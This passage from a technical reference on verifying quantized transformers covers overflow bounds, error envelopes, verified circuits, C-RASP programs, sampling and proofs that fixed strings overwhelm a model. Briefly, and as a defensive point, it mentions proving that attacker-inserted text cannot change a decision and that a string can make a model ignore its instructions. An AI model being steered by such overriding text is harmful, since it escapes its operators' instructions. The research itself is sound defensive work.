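Even an exact proof covers only the prompt it was made for. Changing one word requires a new proof, and the old proof does not make the new one any easier. At Sable's best speed for Qwen2.5-32B, covering all 5²⁰ versions of a 20-word text with five options per word would take more than 900,000 years on one GPU. Running the model on each version would be much faster and would settle the same question for anyone who trusts the computer.

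A proof can show that a model is unsafe, although it does not show that a reply is safe. If someone finds a prompt that makes the committed model give a harmful reply, a proof of that run is a counterexample that the developer cannot dismiss as a forgery.

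## Guarantees over many inputs that are within reach

A few claims that hold for every prompt are already provable for a model with 32 billion parameters. They limit the size of the numbers inside the model but don't constrain its replies. Claims about which token a model chooses would be more useful, but researchers have so far proved them only for small networks, short lists of prompts, or models they altered to make the proof possible.

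### Sums that cannot overflow

In Solberg's integer version of Qwen2.5-32B, the stored weights and the activations they multiply are codes between −127 and 127. A sum of K products therefore satisfies

|a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + … + a_K·w_K| ≤ K · 127²

For K = 2¹⁵, the right side is 528,515,072, just below 2²⁹ = 536,870,912. The longest such sum in the model has 27,648 terms and stays below 446 million, about a fifth of what a signed 32-bit accumulator can hold. The same bound applies to every partial sum, so hardware can add the products in any order without overflow. The bound depends only on the format of the codes and the length of the sum, so it holds for every prompt.

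In attention, both factors of each product depend on the prompt, but their formats still limit their size. Rotating a pair of codes gives numbers of at most 180. A score is the sum of 128 products of these numbers, so it is at most 128 × 180² = 4,147,200, just below 2²². The weighted sum of the values multiplies codes of up to 127 by exponentials of up to 1,024, so over 4,096 tokens it can reach 532,676,608, just below 2²⁹. For longer texts, Solberg's function splits the sum into blocks of 4,096 tokens and rounds each block's total before adding it to the others, which keeps the numbers in range for up to about a million tokens.

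These bounds matter to a verifier because an accumulator that overflows wraps around. Three products of 127 × 127 add up to 48,387, which a signed 16-bit register would store as −17,149. An integer linear program would need an extra variable for every sum that might wrap. Once wrapping has been ruled out, each sum is an ordinary linear expression.

Some hardware clips a sum at the end of its range instead of letting it wrap, but then the result again depends on the order of addition. With a range of −127 to 127, adding 100, 100 and −100 in that order gives 27, while adding 100, −100 and 100 gives 100.

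### Narrower accumulators

Chip designers would like accumulators narrower than 32 bits because they save area and power. The bound above is then too crude, but the weights are constants, so a better one is available:

|sum| ≤ 127 · (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |w_K|)

The dot product at the start of this reference has the weight codes 62, 30, −80 and 51, whose magnitudes add to 223. Its accumulator cannot exceed 127 × 223 = 28,321, so 16 bits are enough. A bound based only on the format of the codes gives 64,516, which would need 17 bits.

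*A2Q* (Colbert, Pappalardo and Petri-Koenig, 2023) trains networks to satisfy such a bound. The designer chooses an accumulator width, and training limits the total magnitude of the weights in each output channel accordingly. The method rounds weights toward zero, so that rounding cannot push the total over the limit. On image classification and image enlargement, it reduced hardware resources by a factor of up to 2.3 compared with 32-bit accumulators, while keeping 99.2% of the floating-point networks' performance.

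The limit is too strict for the long sums in a language model. With signed 8-bit activations and a 16-bit accumulator, the weight magnitudes in a channel can total at most 255, so a channel with 27,648 integer weights could have at most 255 nonzero ones.

*Accumulator-Aware Post-Training Quantization for Large Language Models* (Colbert, Franco and colleagues, 2024) solves this by applying the limit to short stretches of the sum, called tiles. Its method, AXE, works on already trained models and can run inside GPTQ. As GPTQ rounds the weights one by one, AXE keeps separate running totals of the positive and negative codes in the current tile and clips the next weight if it would push either total beyond its limit.

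With unsigned 8-bit activations and a 16-bit accumulator, each budget is 32,767/255, or about 128. A tile of 128 four-bit weights then fits in 16 bits, where the formula based on code widths requires 20. A second accumulator adds the tiles together, and its width has to be

outer width = inner width + log₂(K / tile length), rounded up

For the longest sums in Qwen2.5-32B, which would have 216 tiles, this gives 24 bits.

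The loss of accuracy shrinks as models grow. Compared with 32-bit accumulators, AXE preserved 99% of relative perplexity on the Pythia model with 12 billion parameters, but only 59% or 74% on the one with 70 million, depending on the rounding algorithm. On Llama3 8B, it preserved up to 98% compared with the 16-bit original.

Testing is the usual alternative. Colbert and colleagues report that several inference libraries typically turn off 16-bit accumulation if too many overflows appear in tests. *A2Q+* (2024) argues that measured overflow rates depend on assumptions about the inputs, and that relying on them can introduce vulnerabilities. An attacker needs only one input that makes an important sum overflow.

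This guarantee takes the least work to make bit-precise of any in this section. Solberg's model already has it. For another integer model, a program can add up the magnitudes of the weights in a single pass through the file, which takes minutes at most. The theorem does not cover any step after the sum, including rescaling and choosing a token.

### Staying close to the original model

A stronger guarantee would tie the integer model's choices to those of the 16-bit model that its developers tested. Suppose a proof shows that, for every prompt in a set, each of the integer model's logits is within ε, called the error envelope, of the 16-bit model's. The margin rule that Karim gives then implies that both models choose the same token whenever the 16-bit model's top logit leads every other by more than 2ε, because the top logit can fall by at most ε and a rival can rise by at most ε.

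The table applies the rule to two invented prompts, as if the largest difference that Karim measured on Qwen2.5-0.5B, 0.21, were a proved envelope.

| | Reference logit | Worst case in the integer model |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt A, top token | 14.30 | 14.09 |
| Prompt A, runner-up | 13.70 | 13.91 |
| Prompt B, top token | 14.30 | 14.09 |
| Prompt B, runner-up | 14.00 | 14.21 |

Prompt A has a lead of 0.60, which is more than 0.42, so its top token would not change. Prompt B has a lead of 0.30, so its top two tokens could change places. But Karim's 0.21 comes from a single sequence of 512 tokens, and another text could produce a larger difference.

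The rule also applies to the integer model's lead. If that lead is greater than 2ε, the reference must have the same top token. A server could check each token this way without running the reference, and run the reference only when the lead is too small, much as CoMPAQt does for classifiers. If every token of a greedy reply passes, the whole reply is the same as the reference's, because both models receive the same text at every step.

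Bounding the change in each logit separately can make the guarantee looser than necessary. If quantization raised every logit by 0.2, ε would be 0.2 even though the differences between logits had not changed. A verifier can avoid this by bounding the change in those differences directly.

The envelope has to be narrow to be useful. Du and colleagues found a median lead of 5.9 in replies that stayed the same across number formats, so an envelope of 3 would be too wide for many tokens.

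### Envelopes for small networks

*Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, November 2026) introduces the newest method for computing envelopes. The method uses zonotopes, a representation with shared unknowns like the one in DeepT.

The method's contribution is to treat rounding and clipping together. Suppose a neuron's sum x lies between 2.2 and 5.6. The rounded output is x plus an error of at most one half, which adds one new unknown. If x can also pass the clipping limit, a single sloping band covers both operations, so the verifier still adds only one unknown. A second version of the method also records limits on each output (2 and 6 in this example) and uses linear programming to compute the final bounds.

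They tested both versions on ACAS Xu, a set of networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network has five inputs and six hidden layers of 50 neurons. The experiment covered ten networks, three bit widths and five sizes of input region, all around the same point. The table shows the average width of the interval that must contain the quantization error, so smaller numbers are better. The last column gives results for the fast first stage of QEBVerif, an earlier tool.

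| Input radius | Zonotopes | Zonotopes with limits | QEBVerif |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 | 1.4 | 8.5 |
| 6 | 7.7 | 4.7 | 14.9 |
| 13 | 175.0 | 111.9 | 74.0 |
| 19 | 512.2 | 326.5 | 194.4 |
| 26 | 1,108.4 | 705.6 | 435.0 |

The methods are fast, averaging 0.002 seconds for plain zonotopes, 0.38 seconds with limits and 0.56 seconds for QEBVerif. But the bounds widen quickly with the radius. When the radius grew about ninefold, the intervals from the version with limits became about 500 times as wide.

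Very little of that width is real quantization error. At radius 19, going from 6 to 10 bits changed the zonotope bounds by less than 0.3%, although the 10-bit network must be much closer to the original. Debbas and colleagues bound the original and quantized networks separately and subtract the results. Each analysis adds its own unknowns for neurons that might be on or off, and these do not cancel in the subtraction. This is probably the main source of the looseness, since giving both networks the same unknowns for the input left the average width almost unchanged.

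### Why envelopes widen with depth

Each layer passes on the error it receives and adds some of its own. If a layer can enlarge an incoming error by a factor of at most L, and its own rounding adds at most r, then

new ε = L · old ε + r

The result after many layers depends mostly on L. The table shows it for 64 layers, with r = 0.001.

| L | ε after 64 layers |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.064 |
| 1.05 | 0.43 |
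| 1.1 | 4.4 |
| 1.2 | 584 |

A transformer layer adds its output to the residual stream, so in a simple worst-case bound, L is 1 plus the sensitivity of the layer's own computation, and is always at least 1. The envelope is already too wide at L = 1.1, judged by Du and colleagues' median lead.

Worst-case factors are also much larger than typical ones. If each of 5,120 inputs to a sum can be off by η, the sum can be off by η times the total magnitude of the weights, but only if every error has the sign that makes the result worse. With random signs and weights of similar size, the typical error would be smaller by a factor of about √5,120 ≈ 72, but random signs can't be assumed in a proof about every prompt.

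Measured errors stay small. Karim compared the residual streams of the integer and floating-point versions of two mixture-of-experts models over 16 layers, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for rows that point in the same direction. The median similarity stayed above 0.999. In the larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, similarity at one position fell to 0.97 at one layer, then recovered to 0.9988 by the last. The formula above cannot account for such a recovery because it only adds error.

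An envelope for an integer transformer could be bit-precise if the verifier added a band for every rounding step and rounded its own bounds outward. By the earlier estimate for CROWN, one round of bounds for a ten-token prompt to Qwen2.5-32B would take about a day on a GPU. The reference model would need its own bounds, and the resulting envelope would almost certainly be wider than any lead. For a transformer with one or two layers and a small set of prompts, a useful envelope seems achievable now.

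### A verified circuit at the scale of GPT-2

Researchers can prove more by choosing a short list of prompts and changing the model until the proof becomes easy. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, did both with a model the size of GPT-2 Small. Given a text with an open quotation mark, the model had to prefer the closing mark, single or double, that matched it.

Somani verified four properties of a circuit, meaning a few of the model's connections with all the others set to zero. The proof covers a fixed list of 1,280 prompts, half for each kind of quotation mark.

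| Property | What the proof establishes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Equivalence | The circuit makes the same choice as a short reference program | all 1,280 prompts |
| Invariance | Changing irrelevant parts of the text leaves the choice the same | all 1,280 prompts |
| Necessity | Removing any connection changes the choice for some prompt | 640 prompts for each of three connections |
| Robustness | Moving every number in the last residual row by up to 0.01 leaves the choice the same | all prompts, with a smallest safe distance of 0.01515 |

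The model needed several changes first. Somani started from a version with sparsemax attention and LeakyReLU, an activation function made of two straight lines. It had a loss of 3.1969, compared with 3.1340 for an ordinary GPT-2 trained in the same way. (Loss is the logarithm of perplexity.)

Over 5,000 further training steps, Somani then replaced the standard deviation with a constant in all 25 of the model's layer normalizations. The next weight matrix can absorb division by a constant, so normalization no longer needs a separate operation. The loss rose by only 0.0087, to 3.2056.

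This is encouraging for existing models, because one of the hardest operations can be removed after training, without training a new model from scratch. Removing it took further training on about 1.3 billion tokens of text. For a 32-billion-parameter model, training on that many tokens would take about 2.5 × 10²⁰ operations, at the usual six per parameter per token, or about a month on a GPU that performs 10¹⁴ operations per second. It is unknown whether that much training would be enough for a model of this size.

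Somani found direct encodings of the extracted circuits intractable because of attention's bilinear terms at a width of 768. Small exact circuits were also hard to find. One circuit with 17 connections gave the right answer on 511 of 512 new prompts, but a single error makes an exact claim false. For a similar task with brackets, the only exact circuit kept all 144 attention heads.

Somani therefore built a circuit instead of looking for one, replacing an attention head in the middle of the model with a short program that uses the tokens' identities and positions to determine where the head attends. This attention pattern is constant for a given prompt, so no products of queries and keys remain. Somani then trained only the matrices that carry the head's output.

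Freezing the rest of the model was important because earlier attempts had trained the whole model, which learned to do the task without the program. With everything else frozen, removing the program also removes everything the new training added. The original model did have another way to do the task, however, since it still made the right choice on 1,256 of the 1,280 prompts with the two heads that Somani first selected switched off.

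### What Somani's proofs cover

The final circuit runs from the embeddings through the first feed-forward block and the program to the two logits. For each prompt, the verifier computes these logits as exact fractions. Checking all four properties on all 1,280 prompts took 67 seconds, with no time spent on solver search. An older encoding needed about 494 seconds to build the formula for a single prompt, so building them all would have taken about a week.

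Equivalence and invariance could therefore have come from running the circuit on each prompt. Robustness is different because it covers infinitely many changes to the last row. It holds whenever

lead > ε · (|u₁ − v₁| + |u₂ − v₂| + …)

where u and v are the rows of the output matrix for the two quotation marks, and ε is the largest change to any number. This is a version of the margin rule, with the exact effect of the change in place of a general bound.

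The proofs concern exact rational arithmetic, but the deployed model runs in floating point. Somani measured a difference of at most 1.11 × 10⁻⁸ between the exact and floating-point logits but did not prove a bound. The robustness result could help close this gap. If someone proved that rounding never changes a number in the last row by more than 0.01, and also bounded the rounding in the final product, the choice would carry over to the deployed model. Such a bound should be manageable because the circuit has so few steps.

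The claim also compares only two tokens, so a third token could have a higher logit than both. It applies only to the altered model, whose perplexity rose from 24.67 to 25.57 when the program was inserted. It covers only the prompts on the list, and Somani reports a prompt outside the list on which the circuit fails.

For an integer transformer, the discrete part of this guarantee is available today without changing the model. Solberg's software processes about 2,200 tokens per second for Qwen2.5-32B, so running 1,280 prompts of 30 tokens would take less than 20 seconds. A form with three fields and 100 options for each has a million versions, and running them all would take about four hours. The result would be exact for the deployed bits and cover the full model and its whole vocabulary, but only for the next token. Longer replies take more time, roughly in proportion to the number of tokens.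 Proofs of single runs could convince people who do not trust the operator's computer, but would take 41 to 50 times as much computation.

### Replacing the whole network with a program

In *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs*, Jiang, Hague and colleagues (2026) verify programs used in place of an entire transformer. The programs are written in C-RASP, a small language for counting earlier tokens and comparing the counts. For example, a C-RASP program can check whether brackets balance by testing that closing brackets never outnumber opening ones and that the totals match at the end.

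Jiang and colleagues translate such programs into Lustre, a language for embedded systems that already has good verification tools. The proofs can cover texts of every length, which testing a list of prompts cannot. Learning and verifying each test program took at most 300 seconds combined. But they learn the programs from examples, and a proof about a program establishes nothing about the weights of a trained transformer.

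A program that matches a network on every example in a dataset can still differ from it on other inputs. Somani tested a proposed program for tracking quotation marks, which agreed with a circuit on the whole dataset. A solver then found a three-symbol input for which the program output a double quotation mark but a small network fitted to the circuit output a single one.

### Text that a model provably ignores

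A different kind of proof covers far more prompts than anyone could run. *Provably Overwhelming Transformer Models with Designed Inputs* (Stambler, Nezhadi and Coudron, 2025) says that a fixed string overwhelms a model if the model's next token stays the same whatever text, up to a given length, comes between the string and a fixed last token.

Their proof first limits how much attention the free text can receive. If F is the largest possible total of the free tokens' exponentials and S is the smallest possible total for the fixed tokens, the free text's share is at most

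F / (S + F)

If 500 fixed tokens have exponentials of at least 1 and 20 free tokens have exponentials of at most 1.5, the free tokens' share of the total is at most 30/530, or 5.7%. With only 100 fixed tokens, it could be as high as 23%.

From this, the algorithm computes how far any logit can move between two versions of the free text. It then runs the model on one version. If the top token's lead is more than twice the largest possible movement, every version gives the same token. The margin rule applies to two prompts just as it did to two models.

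Tests of the method used a model with a single layer and 512 numbers per token, and covered only free text that rearranges a given passage. This is still a large set, since 25 different tokens can be arranged in about 1.6 × 10²⁵ orders. Some of the fixed strings, which had up to 500 tokens, overwhelmed the model. The bounds hardly changed for fixed strings shorter than about 180 tokens. As the model generated text, some strings continued to overwhelm it, while for others the proof failed after a few tokens.

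Rearranging the tokens also made the proof easier, because Stambler and colleagues define the model's normalization using averages over the whole text, which do not depend on token order. The researchers consider the bounds for deeper models too loose to be useful.

A causal language model would make part of the problem easier, because the fixed string comes first and its keys and values would be constants in every layer. The last token's query would still vary from the second layer onward, as would everything at the free tokens. A bit-precise version for one integer layer would need only table values for the exponentials and some allowance for rounding, and should run about as fast as the original. Over 64 layers, its error would grow in the same way as an envelope's.

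Such a proof could show that text added by an attacker cannot change a particular decision. It could also show that a string makes a model ignore part of its instructions, a use that Stambler and colleagues suggest for safety evaluations.

### Proofs of average accuracy

A guarantee can also allow some failures. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues prove lower bounds on a model's accuracy over all its inputs. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general form, in which a verifier program takes the weights and an explanation of how the model works, and returns an accuracy that the model is certain to reach.

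The models are transformers with one attention layer that find the largest of K numbers. With 64 possible numbers and K = 4, there are 16.8 million inputs, few enough to run them all. But an explanation of how the model works can reduce the number of checks. If attention always gives more weight to the larger of two numbers, a proof could rely on checking the 4,096 possible pairs instead of every sequence.

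Gross and colleagues found that better explanations led to shorter proofs, and that a loose bound indicated an inaccurate explanation. Their main obstacle was small errors that accumulated and had no structure an explanation could capture. A proof has to assume that these errors combine in the worst possible way, which is also why envelopes widen. The models they studied have no feed-forward blocks or normalization.

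An integer model this small does not need a compact proof, because running it on every input gives its exact accuracy in the deployed arithmetic within minutes. Nobody has an explanation of a large model that is complete enough to use in such a proof.

### Sampling

The least compute-intensive way to get evidence about a large set of prompts is to test a random sample. If a model fails on a fraction f of the prompts, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. For f = 1/1,000,000 and n = 3,000,000, this is about 5%. After three million tests without a failure, one can conclude with 95% confidence that the model fails on fewer than one prompt in a million. Solberg's software would take about 11 hours to run these tests for a property of the next token on 30-token prompts.

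The tests run the deployed program, so their results reflect every rounding and overflow. However, the conclusion applies only to the distribution the prompts were drawn from, and users and attackers will choose prompts differently. Karim similarly notes that random checks on a dishonest server give only a probability of catching it.

An attacker needs only one failing prompt, and many can exist even when every sampled prompt passes. There are about 6.6 × 10⁵¹ prompts of ten tokens, so a failure rate of one in a million would leave about 6.6 × 10⁴⁵ that fail.
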